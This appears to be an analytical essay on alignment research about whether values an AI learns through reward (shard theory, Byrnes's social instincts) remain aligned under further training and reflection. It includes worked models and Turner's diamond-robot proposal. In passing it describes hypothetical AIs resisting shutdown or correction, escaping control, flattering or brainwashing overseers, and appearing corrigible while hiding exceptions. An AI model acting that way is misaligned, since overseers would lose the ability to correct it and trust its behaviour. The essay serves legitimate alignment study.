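# Are values learned through shards or social instincts stable enough to stay aligned?

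## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues what people would want it to pursue. In many proposals, researchers first choose a goal and then look for a way to give an AI exactly that goal. Two research programmes are based instead on human beings, who mostly come to care about one another although nobody wrote that goal into them. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is the study of how repeated reward builds many separate values in a learner, with the aim of shaping the ones an AI ends up with. Steven Byrnes's social-instinct approach would copy the inborn drives behind human kindness into an AI and let its values grow from them. Under both approaches the AI learns its values, and learned values can change.

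Suppose a company has trained an AI agent to care about people by rewarding it for helping its users, telling them the truth, and backing off when they objected. The agent passes every test of kindness the company can think of. Then it works on projects that last for months, and it runs into questions that never came up before. A woman with advanced dementia refuses the treatment she asked for in writing ten years ago. Which of her wishes should a caring agent follow? If somebody copies a human brain into software, is the copy a person? Does caring about people mean giving them what they ask for, what makes them happy, or what they would ask for if they knew more? The possible answers all fit the agent's training about equally well, because they lead to different actions only in cases the training left out. So the agent reasons its way to one of them and acts on it from then on.

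In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd works through a near-term version of this problem. He imagines an agent, nicknamed SuperClaude, that runs on a large language model, is very nice, and thinks at length to solve complex problems. Its long chains of thought are likely to go far beyond what its training covered, and some may turn to its own goals. Herd thinks it is very hard to predict what the agent would conclude about them. The conclusion would matter as long as the agent had enough memory to carry it into later work.

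### Reward, values and reflection

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward function gives the score, and the learning algorithm then changes the agent so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely in similar situations.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with reward need not come to want reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends, and the first bite releases reward in your brain. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. Those thoughts were mostly about the shop being nearby and the friends being fun, and few were about reward, so you come to like pizza and friends. Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in the can, which teaches it trash-collecting habits. Even if the robot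 later works out that the button changes its values, it has no motive to seize the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and stop collecting trash.

How widely this applies is open to dispute. In a note added in 2023, Turner ties the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly from the score without planning with a model of the world. He thinks the main lessons apply more widely, but that the training set-up will strongly affect which values develop. He also grants that a capable agent may well care about reward to some lesser degree.

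The distinction between reward and values is useful whether or not one accepts the essay's argument. Reward is the score an agent receives. A value is a learned influence, produced by that scoring, that makes the agent favour some outcomes or actions over others. Pain and the pleasure of being liked are innate drives that do the scoring, so they count as reward.

Reflection is an agent's reasoning about its own values, in which it notices and settles conflicts between them. *Broad picture of human values*, by Thane Ruthenis, gives the example of a child who learns that some acts are good and others bad, and forms habits to match. As an adult, she may read those habits as duties that bind her whatever the consequences, which makes her a deontologist. Or she may become a utilitarian, deciding that the habits were always rules of thumb for making people happy and dropping any that fail to do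 so. The same upbringing can lead to either reading, and nothing in the habits themselves settles which is correct.

Some changes of this kind are fine. For example, a man who enjoys pork but objects to killing might give up pork after reading convincing proof that pigs have feelings, because his earlier values already committed him to doing so. Value drift here means a change that the agent would not have approved of based on its earlier values, such as a slide into addiction.

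### The two approaches

In shard theory, a shard is a value that past reinforcement built up in certain contexts and that is active in similar ones. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of seeing a friend smile, which triggers reward and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to tell a joke. This builds a "friendship-shard" that pulls the person towards the friend's company whenever the friend is near. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes the theory as a research programme on how an agent's history of reinforcement relates to the values it learns. If that relation is regular enough, a developer could choose the history that produces the desired values. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope partly about whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless, coherent maximiser or a mishmash of desires that switch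 on in different situations. Shard theorists lean towards the second view and count on some of those desires being good.

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical general AI that learns as he thinks the human brain does, by continual reinforcement learning with a model of the world. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he describes two ways to make one safe. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the AI should try to do and build it to try that. On the social-instinct path, they work out which circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem underlie compassion and moral feeling, and install versions of them in the AI, presumably after editing them to reduce spite and the lust for power. Designers using this second method don't know in advance exactly which goals the AI will have, so their confidence in it has to come from understanding the process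 that produces those goals. Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both paths for now, partly because they can be combined.

### Three ways for a value to hold

"Stable" can mean three things here. A value is stable against further training if later reward doesn't change it. It is stable against new knowledge if the agent still has it, and it still refers to something, after the agent's picture of the world has changed. The hard cases are ontological shifts, in which the agent's concepts themselves change and an old value may no longer refer to anything. Someone who cares about human souls and comes to believe that there are none can move that care to human minds, perhaps with some anguish, as Ruthenis puts it in *Value Formation*. Finally, a value is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it after thinking its values through, even if it could rewrite itself.

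A value can have one of these kinds of stability without the others. A fear of spiders can persist however much someone reads about how harmless they are, even if that person would gladly pay a therapist to remove it. Devotion to God may survive every doubt about whether devotion is worthwhile, then collapse when the believer stops believing in God. An AI could endorse honesty each time it considers the matter while its developer trains it to flatter customers. Its endorsement does not protect its honesty from a training process it does not control.

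So if a test shows that a value survives more training, we still learn little about what the agent would do with that value on reflection. The dementia case is a problem of new situations and reflection, so a thousand more training episodes with ordinary users would not solve it.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument below combines points from several authors, none of whom states it in this form. Some of the best points come from people who would like these approaches to work.

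1. Only a small region of the possible values is aligned, meaning that an AI with those values would bring about a future people could accept.
2. Reward and innate drives fix only roughly which values an agent forms.
3. Reflection turns small differences, in the starting values or in how the agent settles conflicts among them, into large differences in outcome.
4. Corrections that developers make in training do not reliably survive this.

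Therefore neither shard theory nor the social-instinct approach is likely to reach the aligned region and stay there.

A crude model shows how the parts of the sceptic's argument fit together. Suppose the aligned region has radius *r*, an agent's values start at distance *d* from its centre, and each round of reflection multiplies that distance by *k*. After *n* rounds the distance is *d* × *k*ⁿ. If *r* is 1 and *k* is 1.2, an agent that starts inside the region, at 0.5, is outside after four rounds (0.5 × 1.2⁴ is about 1.04). If *k* is 0.8, an agent that starts far outside, at 3, is inside after five (3 × 0.8⁵ is about 0.98). The sceptic holds that *r* is small, that *d* is often large relative to *r*, that *k* is above 1, and that reducing *d* in training does not last. Values do not really lie along a line, and reflection may lead to one of several distinct outcomes rather than multiply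 the distance steadily. Still, the model shows that much depends on *k*. If reflection shrinks errors, a rough start is good enough, provided that reflection moves values towards the aligned region and not towards some other stable point.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a recent essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, presents a very good future as a narrow target. It compares such a future to an uninhabited island that could be large and close or small and far off. Forethought counts a future as "mostly-great" only if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. A future that people could accept is a lower standard and presumably an easier target. The target may also be poorly defined. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis raises the possibility that humans are too incoherent and philosophically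 confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite.

A point Turner makes in *Reward is not the optimization target* implies that training only roughly produces the values a designer intends. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around. Training then favours agents that seek red things as strongly as agents that seek the goal. Any reward coincides with many such features. Turner uses the point to show that agents need not end up wanting reward, but it is equally a reason to doubt that they will end up wanting the one thing the designer had in mind.

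The problem with relying on social instincts is that an AI's copy of them will be imperfect. Byrnes contrasts an easy safety argument with a hard one. Under the easy argument, if the AI fell within the human range in every respect, we could look at how humans behave and expect the same of it. He thinks it won't, because it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, it may have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold, and neuroscientists will probably not recover all of the relevant circuits. He suggests we might realistically hope to recover something like the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of human social intuition. The hard argument is then the only one left, and it needs a detailed account of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feeling, which Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written yet.

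Most of the support for the claim about reflection comes from Ruthenis. *Value Formation* models an agent that starts with many learned tendencies, tries to work out what they are for, and merges them into fewer, more general values. The order of merging matters. For example, someone might like looking at spiders, like reading about them, and want to flee when one is near, all with equal strength. In a country with few spiders, the two likings merge into "I like spiders", and when she later moves somewhere full of them, she treats her fear as a nuisance to suppress or work around. Had she met spiders from the start, she might have settled on "kind of neat, but they freak me out". In this model, the result also depends on the agent's initial tendencies, the structure of the world, and the information the agent happens to meet. The agent can also make a mistake, or take a short cut by adopting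 a ready-made ideology. Ruthenis warns that even from a well-chosen starting point, perhaps only some of the possible end points leave humanity alive.

Ruthenis is less sure that order matters so much for every kind of machine. In humans, a merged value is itself reinforced and becomes harder to change, while the values it came from weaken. An AI whose network no longer changes after training keeps its original tendencies, so it could go back to them, undo a bad merger and try again. On his account, this would make the outcome depend less on accidents of history but wouldn't make a good outcome more likely.

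*Two paths forward* is the clearest source for the claim that corrections fail to last, and its concern is continual learning. Developers choose the AI's "childhood", but the AI later acts and keeps learning in a world they do not control. Byrnes compares them to parents who shape a child's behaviour quite well while the child lives at home. The child then spends years in a distant city and often finds that other habits and beliefs fit better. As a first approximation, he says, we should mostly forget about the childhood environment when asking what a brain-like AGI will be like after a long time in the world. He qualifies this because an AI may take irreversible actions early on, and because it can edit its own code more easily than people can edit their brains, which could lock in its early desires.

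### The opposing case

Defenders of learned values argue that an AI's values don't have to be exactly right to avoid catastrophe, because values can overlap by degrees. Two decent people can disagree about euthanasia and still treat each other well, and an AI whose idea of kindness is slightly off may still treat people well in nearly every situation. A value also doesn't have to produce good behaviour everywhere. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, describes a man who is kind except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. As long as he doesn't start out in that house and knows what it does to him, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the trait. Defenders add that even if few of the possible values are good ones, they are only hard to reach if developers aren't aiming for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways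 of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

Agents also defend what they care about. A parent who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop loving them, because she can foresee that they would be worse off. *Broad picture of human values* extends this to shards, which resist changes that would lead to less of whatever they favour. If an AI already cares about people when it becomes able to rewrite itself, caring about them gives it a reason to keep that value.

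Human values come from rough drives and an unplanned education, and people reflect and learn all their lives, yet many of them stay kind. Byrnes notes that the controlled path has no such existence proof in nature, and he is relatively more hopeful that the social-instinct path is feasible. His remark about childhood can also support either side, since he expects the early training to fade, while the innate drives stay in place and keep shaping what the agent learns. Even Ruthenis thinks that human reflection probably comes out all right whichever of its possible end points it reaches, because each would fairly represent what we wanted, though he does not extend that confidence to an AI.

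## How narrow the target is

The claim that only a small region of possible values is aligned comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless whatever steers it has inherited human values in detail. He describes minds that have nearly all of those values but lack one. A mind without boredom, by which he means the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third could make real discoveries without being conscious, so no one would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a machine is possible.

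Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, not that every omission would. He also expects the objection that any intelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless. Someone who moves to a new city and wants good dinners might try twenty restaurants, pick the best one, and be sick of it after a month. An agent that maximises the quality of its dinners would also try several places, but it would stop once further searching was unlikely to be worthwhile, and then eat the same meal every night. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky rates the chance of human-like boredom as medium for a species that evolved and low for an AI that ended up maximising paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. Some commenters disagree, because a mind that keeps repeating itself has probably missed something better. That is a good reason to explore while there is still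 something to find, but it doesn't explain why people still want a change afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the missing-novelty case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect it to happen, since engineers skilled enough to install everything except a taste for novelty could surely also stop the AI from escaping before they had finished. They use the case to distinguish an AI that has the full set of human values at a low weight from one that has some human-like values and lacks others. The first could act on human values once its other wants were satisfied, but satisfying the second's wants wouldn't supply the values it lacks. The second AI could have drives resembling curiosity and conservationism, and people might call it humane. Once it was powerful enough,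 it might keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, much as a conservationist might remove malarial mosquitoes from nature.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith identifies "extremal Goodhart" as the nearest thing he finds to a formal argument for why a small omission would do so much damage. Two scores can agree well across ordinary options but diverge when someone searches a huge space for the option that scores highest on one of them. For example, sweetness is a fair guide to which dessert on a normal menu people will like, but the sweetest possible dessert is a bowl of syrup, which few people would like. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because somebody would have to explain when and why the two scores diverge. He also repeats Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of "slightly different". Each one deletes a whole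 value instead of getting every value a little wrong.

Grace's essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* compares learning values to learning faces. A face without a nose looks wrong, so one could call faces fragile too, but programs that learn to draw faces don't tend to leave off the nose. A commenter doubts the comparison, arguing that a maximiser would look for bugs in its model of morality and exploit them. I think both sides have a point, because drawing a typical face is a different task from searching for the image with the highest face score.

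An AI that does what it expects a kind person would do is doing something like the first task. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that does the second and is powerful enough that nobody can interrupt its search.

### Partial overlap

Quintin Pope thinks that learned values form a continuous distribution, a range of values that an agent may act on. Which ones it acts on depends heavily on the situation, and the distribution shifts as the agent meets new situations. A woman might be strict about honesty in court and relaxed about it while planning a surprise party, and neither setting shows her "true" view of honesty. Pope therefore rejects the fragility argument's assumption that a person and an AI each have one exact set of true values, which are very unlikely to match, and that any mismatch loses everything. If each has a range of values instead, the two ranges can partly overlap, so Pope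 concludes that partial alignment is possible and still has worth. He adds that agents extend old values to new situations by something like moral philosophy.

One reader answered that values have very many dimensions, so being "off by a bit" can mean almost no overlap. Pope agreed that his view doesn't make alignment trivial, but he still thought it was easier to make two spreads overlap than to make two sets of exact points coincide.

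A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two probability distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose means differ by δ, it equals exp(−δ²/8). If an AI differs from people by 0.5 on one dimension, such as how much honesty counts against tact, the overlap is exp(−1/32), or about 0.97. If it differs by 0.5 on each of *n* independent dimensions, the overlaps multiply to exp(−*n*/32).

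| Dimensions (*n*) | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The objection's arithmetic is right, but the AI's values can still be close to human ones when the two distributions barely overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, two sets of values drawn at random from the human distribution typically lie about 44.7 units apart. A set drawn from the human distribution and one drawn from the AI's typically lie about 47.4 units apart, only 6% further. The overlap is close to zero because a thousand small differences together are enough to identify which distribution a sample came from. Similarly, an hour of conversation might be enough to tell almost any Canadian from almost any Californian, even though the two would understand each other well.

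Multiplying the dimensions together also makes them all equally important and lets a failure on any one ruin the total. Suppose, loosely, that each dimension of the future comes out 97% right. If the future's worth is the average, it is 97% however many dimensions there are, but if it is the product, a thousand dimensions leave almost nothing. Yudkowsky's examples support multiplying, since a universe full of discoveries is worth little if nobody is conscious. Pope's argument depends on something closer to an average. Human lives seem to work in both ways. Nothing makes up for everyone being dead, but friendship can partly make up for poor health, and music for a dull job.

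Errors needn't be independent either. People who care a lot about honesty may also tend to care about keeping promises. Suppose every pair of the 1,000 dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, and the AI cares slightly too little about everything, so it is 0.5 too low on every dimension. The overlap is then 0.94. But if the AI is 0.5 too high on half of the dimensions and 0.5 too low on the rest, the overlap falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, far worse than in the independent case. Correlation helps only when the AI's errors follow the same pattern as the variation in human values.

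The overlap is also high if few dimensions matter (0.91 with three). Yudkowsky gives some support to a short list in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top and says we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, though, and a short list doesn't help if the AI lacks something on it. An AI that is off by 5 on a single dimension has the same overlap, 0.04, as one that is off by 0.5 on a hundred. People could perhaps live with an AI that was slightly wrong about a hundred things, but hardly with one that put no value on consciousness. So the number of dimensions matters less than whether training tends to weaken values a little or leave some out.

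### A small share for humans

Pope also claims that human-compatible values may not need much weight in an AI for people to do well. If the AI divides resources roughly in proportion to the weight of each value, even a minor value gets a large amount, because the universe is large, and keeping some humans alive takes few resources. The Earth, for example, receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Pope's argument does require the weight to be above zero, because a paperclip maximiser could reflect forever on the ideal paperclip without coming to care about people.

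It is a strong assumption that an AI would divide resources among its values in proportion to their weights. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.001 and something else a weight of 0.999, and it maximises the weighted total. If each value rises in direct proportion to the resources spent on it, people get nothing, because every unit moved to them gives up 0.999 to gain 0.001. If returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount, people get one thousandth of the resources. If returns diminish like a square root, people get about a millionth. A millionth would still be plenty, but the first case shows that a positive weight doesn't guarantee people anything. Pope's conclusion holds only if returns diminish, or the AI can satisfy its main value with resources left over, or its shards bargain for shares and keep to the bargain. It also requires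 that no single value or rival AI takes everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost the same hope, in which an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think this hope is probably an illusion even if the AI sets the resources aside. One reason is that the AI's values aren't separate, so its other goals will affect what it does with the people it keeps. Another is that the phrase has many readings. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. It might also satisfy people's spite along with their love, or hold them forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s.

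These cases show that a small weight on the wrong idea of people's good isn't enough, but not how likely the wrong ideas are. A language model can already recognize that people who ask for freedom don't mean a paradise for nematodes, and an AI that had learned to care about people through dealing with them might well use that knowledge to work out what it cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that knowing what people mean is different from wanting to do it. That is true, but the dispute is then about how well training can aim at the target rather than how large the target is.

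### Whether other people miss it too

Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of perfect experiences inside a machine, or of one perfect experience repeated forever. Yudkowsky, in his examples, treats both futures as having lost nearly everything of value. If those friends still held their views after reflection, they would be no better than paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness net of suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups have similar brains and often similar friends, and they agree about most ordinary choices. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty.

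Carlsmith borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the region. Taken far enough, the idea leads to the absurd conclusion that a person's only safe ruler would be that same person at this very moment, because even a good book or a love affair changes someone's values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He presents it as the result of several common assumptions if nothing limits them, and he asks what limits them in the human case.

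Carlsmith describes the idea that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But he thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, a future can be good by one person's values even if someone with different values designed it, and small differences aren't fatal in themselves. If he is wrong, the target is tiny, but nearly everyone misses it, so missing it is not a fault specific to AIs that learn their values.

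Sceptics can still reply that people mostly differ in how strongly they hold shared values, whereas an AI might lack one of those values altogether. We also tolerate our neighbours partly because none of them can reshape the universe, so our tolerance is poor evidence about what they would do with that power. And a target wide enough to include most humans could still exclude most of the AIs that training might produce. The human case is therefore evidence against the claim that values must match exactly, but it doesn't show how far an AI's values can differ from human ones before people lose what they care about most.

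### Three targets

How narrow the target is depends a good deal on what the AI has to be good enough for, and people arguing about it often conflate three different aims.

The narrowest target is full agreement with human values, which an AI would need if it were to run everything forever without accepting correction. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want after reflection. Carlsmith points out that it is hard to name a human who would be safe in that position.

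A wider target is enough care to leave people good lives. An AI could hit it with odd views about art, or about what to do with distant galaxies, if it left people alive and free and got the essentials of their welfare right. The sceptic's first premise requires only this wider target, because it is about a future people could accept. If humanity lived happily on one planet while an AI used the rest of the universe for something pointless, the outcome would fall short of Forethought's "mostly-great" standard, but many people would gladly take it over extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think the one-planet outcome would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. They also think even that outcome is unlikely, though they deny that the AI's values must be perfect. In principle, they say, an AI could aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, so nobody would have to list every human desire and give each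 a weight.

The more an AI decides by itself, the more exact its care must be. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes compares an AI that mainly thinks about the dangers of superintelligence and shares its conclusions with one that tries to solve the problem alone. The AI acting alone could build whatever future it liked, so its idea of goodness would have to be "spot-on", and slightly mistaken values could be ruinous. The same values could be good enough in the AI that shares its conclusions, because people would still make the decisions, unless it was so persuasive that they decided nothing or it chose to escape their control.

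Corrigibility, the third target, is willingness to be corrected. A corrigible AI tells its developers about its mistakes and lets them change it or shut it down, even when it disagrees with them about what is best. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, claims that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI which starts roughly corrigible tends to become more so. He starts from an AI that tries to act on people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it stay correctable. If people are unhappy with how correctable it is, it has misjudged what they want, so it has a reason to help them find and repair the fault. The next version then starts out more corrigible. In the crude model of distance and reflection, Christiano is claiming that *k* is below 1 for this one trait. His argument doesn't extend to an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human flourishing,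 because that AI would correct its mistakes towards the wrong idea.

The argument's weak step is its assumption that people will notice the fault. Developers can see whether an AI accepted a correction, but they can't easily see why. Imagine an assistant that works for Sara and has become fond of her colleague Ben. It resolves to do whatever Sara asks unless she tries to harm Ben. For years she makes no such request, and the assistant looks perfectly corrigible on every test. Nobody sees a fault to correct, so nothing pushes the assistant back towards the bottom of the bowl.

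That story also shows a tension between corrigibility and the hope of giving an AI values of its own. Defenders of learned values see it as an advantage that an agent protects what it cares about. But an AI that cares about people may resist a correction it expects to hurt them, even if that expectation is wrong. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, objects to designs that treat it as a limit on some other aim, such as making the world good, because that aim gives the AI reasons to resist shutdown. To carry out his proposal, developers would reward a model for actions such as shutting itself down or surrendering power. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, says that essentially no empirical work has tested the idea through benchmarks, training runs or papers, so the claim that the basin is broad rests only on argument.

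Byrnes doubts that the argument carries over to brain-like AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stages a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist dismisses the basin of attraction as wishful thinking without saying why, but he does explain why it would be hard to make such an AI corrigible in the first place. An AI that wants approval now will flatter people, and one that wants their approval eventually will brainwash them. One that takes pride in being helpful will still flatter, because people don't usually find persistent disagreement kind or helpful. Speaking for himself, Byrnes then judges that aiming for corrigibility seems "strictly worse and harder" than his preferred plan. His case is mostly about getting into the basin, so Christiano could be right about its shape and the AI might still start outside it.

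Byrnes's preferred plan is the adviser, an AI that loves finding out what is true and tells people even when they won't like it. This AI also has to care about the future by the right amount. If it cares too much, it will escape control and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what is important. Byrnes tentatively expects a workable middle, because some humans seem to be in it.

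## Values learned as shards

An AI could differ from people in many ways and still leave them good lives, but it would have to care about them. Shard theory is an account of how training could produce that care. Filan introduces it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the two are alike, how a child comes to love her friends is evidence about what an agent will come to care about. The sceptic's second premise is that training produces values but only roughly determines which ones. To judge that, we need to know how a reward changes the agent that receives it.

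### What an update strengthens

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are policy-gradient methods. An agent's policy, written π, gives a probability for each action *a* the agent could take in a situation *s*. The policy depends on a long list of numbers θ, the parameters. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *A* is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result in that situation. The last term measures how much a small increase in each parameter would have raised the log probability of the action. The update therefore strengthens whatever inside the agent pushed it towards the action if the action went better than usual, and weakens it if the action went worse.

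Reward enters this formula only through *A*, a single number that scales the whole change. What was going on in the agent when it acted determines which parameters change and in what proportion. If it walked to a diamond because it saw one, it becomes more responsive to diamonds. It becomes more responsive to reward only if something like a thought about reward helped cause the walk.

As an example, a toy agent has three weights, for "diamond", "shiny" and "small", and adds up those that apply to the object in front of it. If the total is *z*, the agent approaches the object with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All the weights start at 0, so at first it approaches half the time. Approaching a diamond scores +1, approaching a glass bead scores −1, and staying put scores 0 and leaves the weights unchanged. The learning rate is 1, and the advantage is the score.

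One rewarded approach to a diamond raises all three weights to 0.5, because the diamond is also shiny and small. The agent would now approach a bead 73% of the time, although nobody has rewarded it for approaching beads. One penalised approach to a bead then lowers "shiny" and "small" to 0.23 and leaves "diamond" at 0.5. After five such pairs, "diamond" is at 1.41 and the other two are at −0.09, and the agent approaches diamonds 77% of the time and beads 45%.

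The contrast with the beads, more than the reward, made the agent care about diamonds in particular. "Shiny" and "small" still have equal weights, because every object in the training had both properties or neither. The trainer may have cared about shininess but not size, but this training can't teach the agent that difference.

### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's example of a human value is a baby's liking for juice. Juice tastes sweet, the taste triggers reward, and the reward strengthens a reflex to grab and drink any juice in view. Later the baby has a rough picture of the room and knows there is juice behind her. She happens to turn round, sees it, grabs it and drinks. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes, her concept of juice affects what she does, as well as the sight of it.

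The same process also produces crude planning. The baby can already predict the results of some of her movements, and reward strengthens the habit of choosing movements she expects to bring juice into view. She also likes the friendly adult across the room. If she keeps turning between the juice and the adult, she gets neither, so learning favours settling on one. Pope and Turner call this "bidding". Each active shard raises the probability of plans that lead to what it was built around, and the baby follows the plan with the most support.

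The friendship-shard in CHAI's summary could grow in the same way. Someone who began by telling a friend jokes might, years later, book a flight to see them, although no one has ever rewarded her with a smile for booking a flight. By then the value draws on her whole picture of the world. The overview *Shard Theory* suggests that large networks could contain shards complex enough to be modelled as negotiating with one another. That might explain akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement.

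People may not learn values only in this way. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, a 2024 essay by ErisApprentice, compares the theory with research on learning. It finds that the emphasis on context fits conditioning well but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make human values less tied to particular contexts. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. She hasn't eaten it, so the change can't have come from a reward or penalty for eating it. In his model, reward is evidence about how valuable something is to the agent, and other evidence can change the estimate too. If that is right, the same rewards could produce different values in two agents who know different things, which makes the second premise more plausible.

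Turner once argued that an agent would not come to care much about reward because it wouldn't have the concept early in training, when its main values form. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked how this changes for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have.

### Training a robot to want diamonds

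In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tries to describe a whole training process that would produce a chosen value. He picks diamonds because we can define a diamond without settling what a good future looks like. He counts the outcome as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it makes a lot of diamonds. The AI may also care about other things, and he thinks an agent that cared only about maximising diamonds would be extremely hard to build. He warns that he invented many of the details and that he expected advanced AI to come from language models rather than from a robot like the one he describes.

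The robot's network first learns to predict a huge dataset, which gives it concepts for describing the world. Turner expects "diamond" to be among them, partly because of the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. The developers help by including more material about diamonds than usual. The network next learns to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. It then learns to control a real robot body.

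The trainers now start rewarding the robot for going near a diamond and penalising it for some of its other behaviour. Since it can already recognise diamonds and walk towards things, learning "if there is a diamond, move towards it" requires only a small change to the network, and Turner expects the updates to push in roughly that direction.

Rewarding the robot for approaching a diamond could also teach it "go to gems" or "go to shiny objects". So the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object, or some small object, and penalise the robot for approaching these. They might also look inside the network and adjust the scenes until only its diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. They could put a written label under the diamond so that the network represents the diamond more strongly.

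The early timing matters because the robot doesn't yet know that it is being trained, so it can't approach diamonds just to stop the trainers from changing it. If it treats diamonds and sapphires differently, that is because they affect it differently.

Turner thinks nobody has to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count as one. The rule uses the network's own concept of a diamond, which responds more strongly to more typical diamonds, so the robot heads for those. He points out that some people come to love diamonds without such a definition.

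Once the robot has a simple diamond shard, the trainers offer it gambles. They penalise it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. This teaches it to prefer more diamonds over fewer, at least in similar choices.

The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and getting through real mazes. There are no resets between tasks, and the robot keeps its memory. Each task ends with reward near a diamond. Finishing a maze strengthens the skills the robot used to solve it, and also strengthens its attraction to diamonds if it expected to find one at the end. The next task may not need maze skills, but it also has a diamond, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow more than any other. He also expects the robot's concept of a diamond to survive as the network learns stranger concepts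 that could replace it, because the updates keep reinforcing the old one.

By the end of these tasks, the robot can plan a route to a diamond it has never seen. It has also picked up shards for power and winning games, and weaker ones for human approval and reward itself. Later in the story, it reflects on these values and locks them in. This goes well only if the diamond shard is already strong.

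### Other goals and the wrong diamonds

Nate Soares criticized the plan within days, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. One of his objections is that rewarding a robot when it is around diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. He argues that making it intelligent requires environments that reward thinking, and that those rewards then build up other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.

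Turner replies that his tasks do demand thought, and he agrees that other shards will form. The robot starts with skills copied from people, and he thinks reinforcement learning can find better ways to combine them, so it doesn't have to become intelligent from scratch. He compares this with simple statistical formulas that beat human experts, apparently because experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly. A commenter on Turner's original story doubts that reinforcement learning would get the robot much beyond imitation, because policy-gradient methods need so many trials.

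That reply explains where the intelligence comes from better than it explains what happens to the goals. Turner expects the diamond shard to win because a diamond is present at every reward. But planning and gathering information also help in nearly every task, so by the same reasoning, reward should strengthen something like curiosity about as consistently as the diamond shard. Likewise, an AI trained to be kind through demanding work might become kind but also very attached to getting the work done. Whether that second value is dangerous depends on what happens when the two conflict, and Soares thinks that reflection on such conflicts would make the plan fail.

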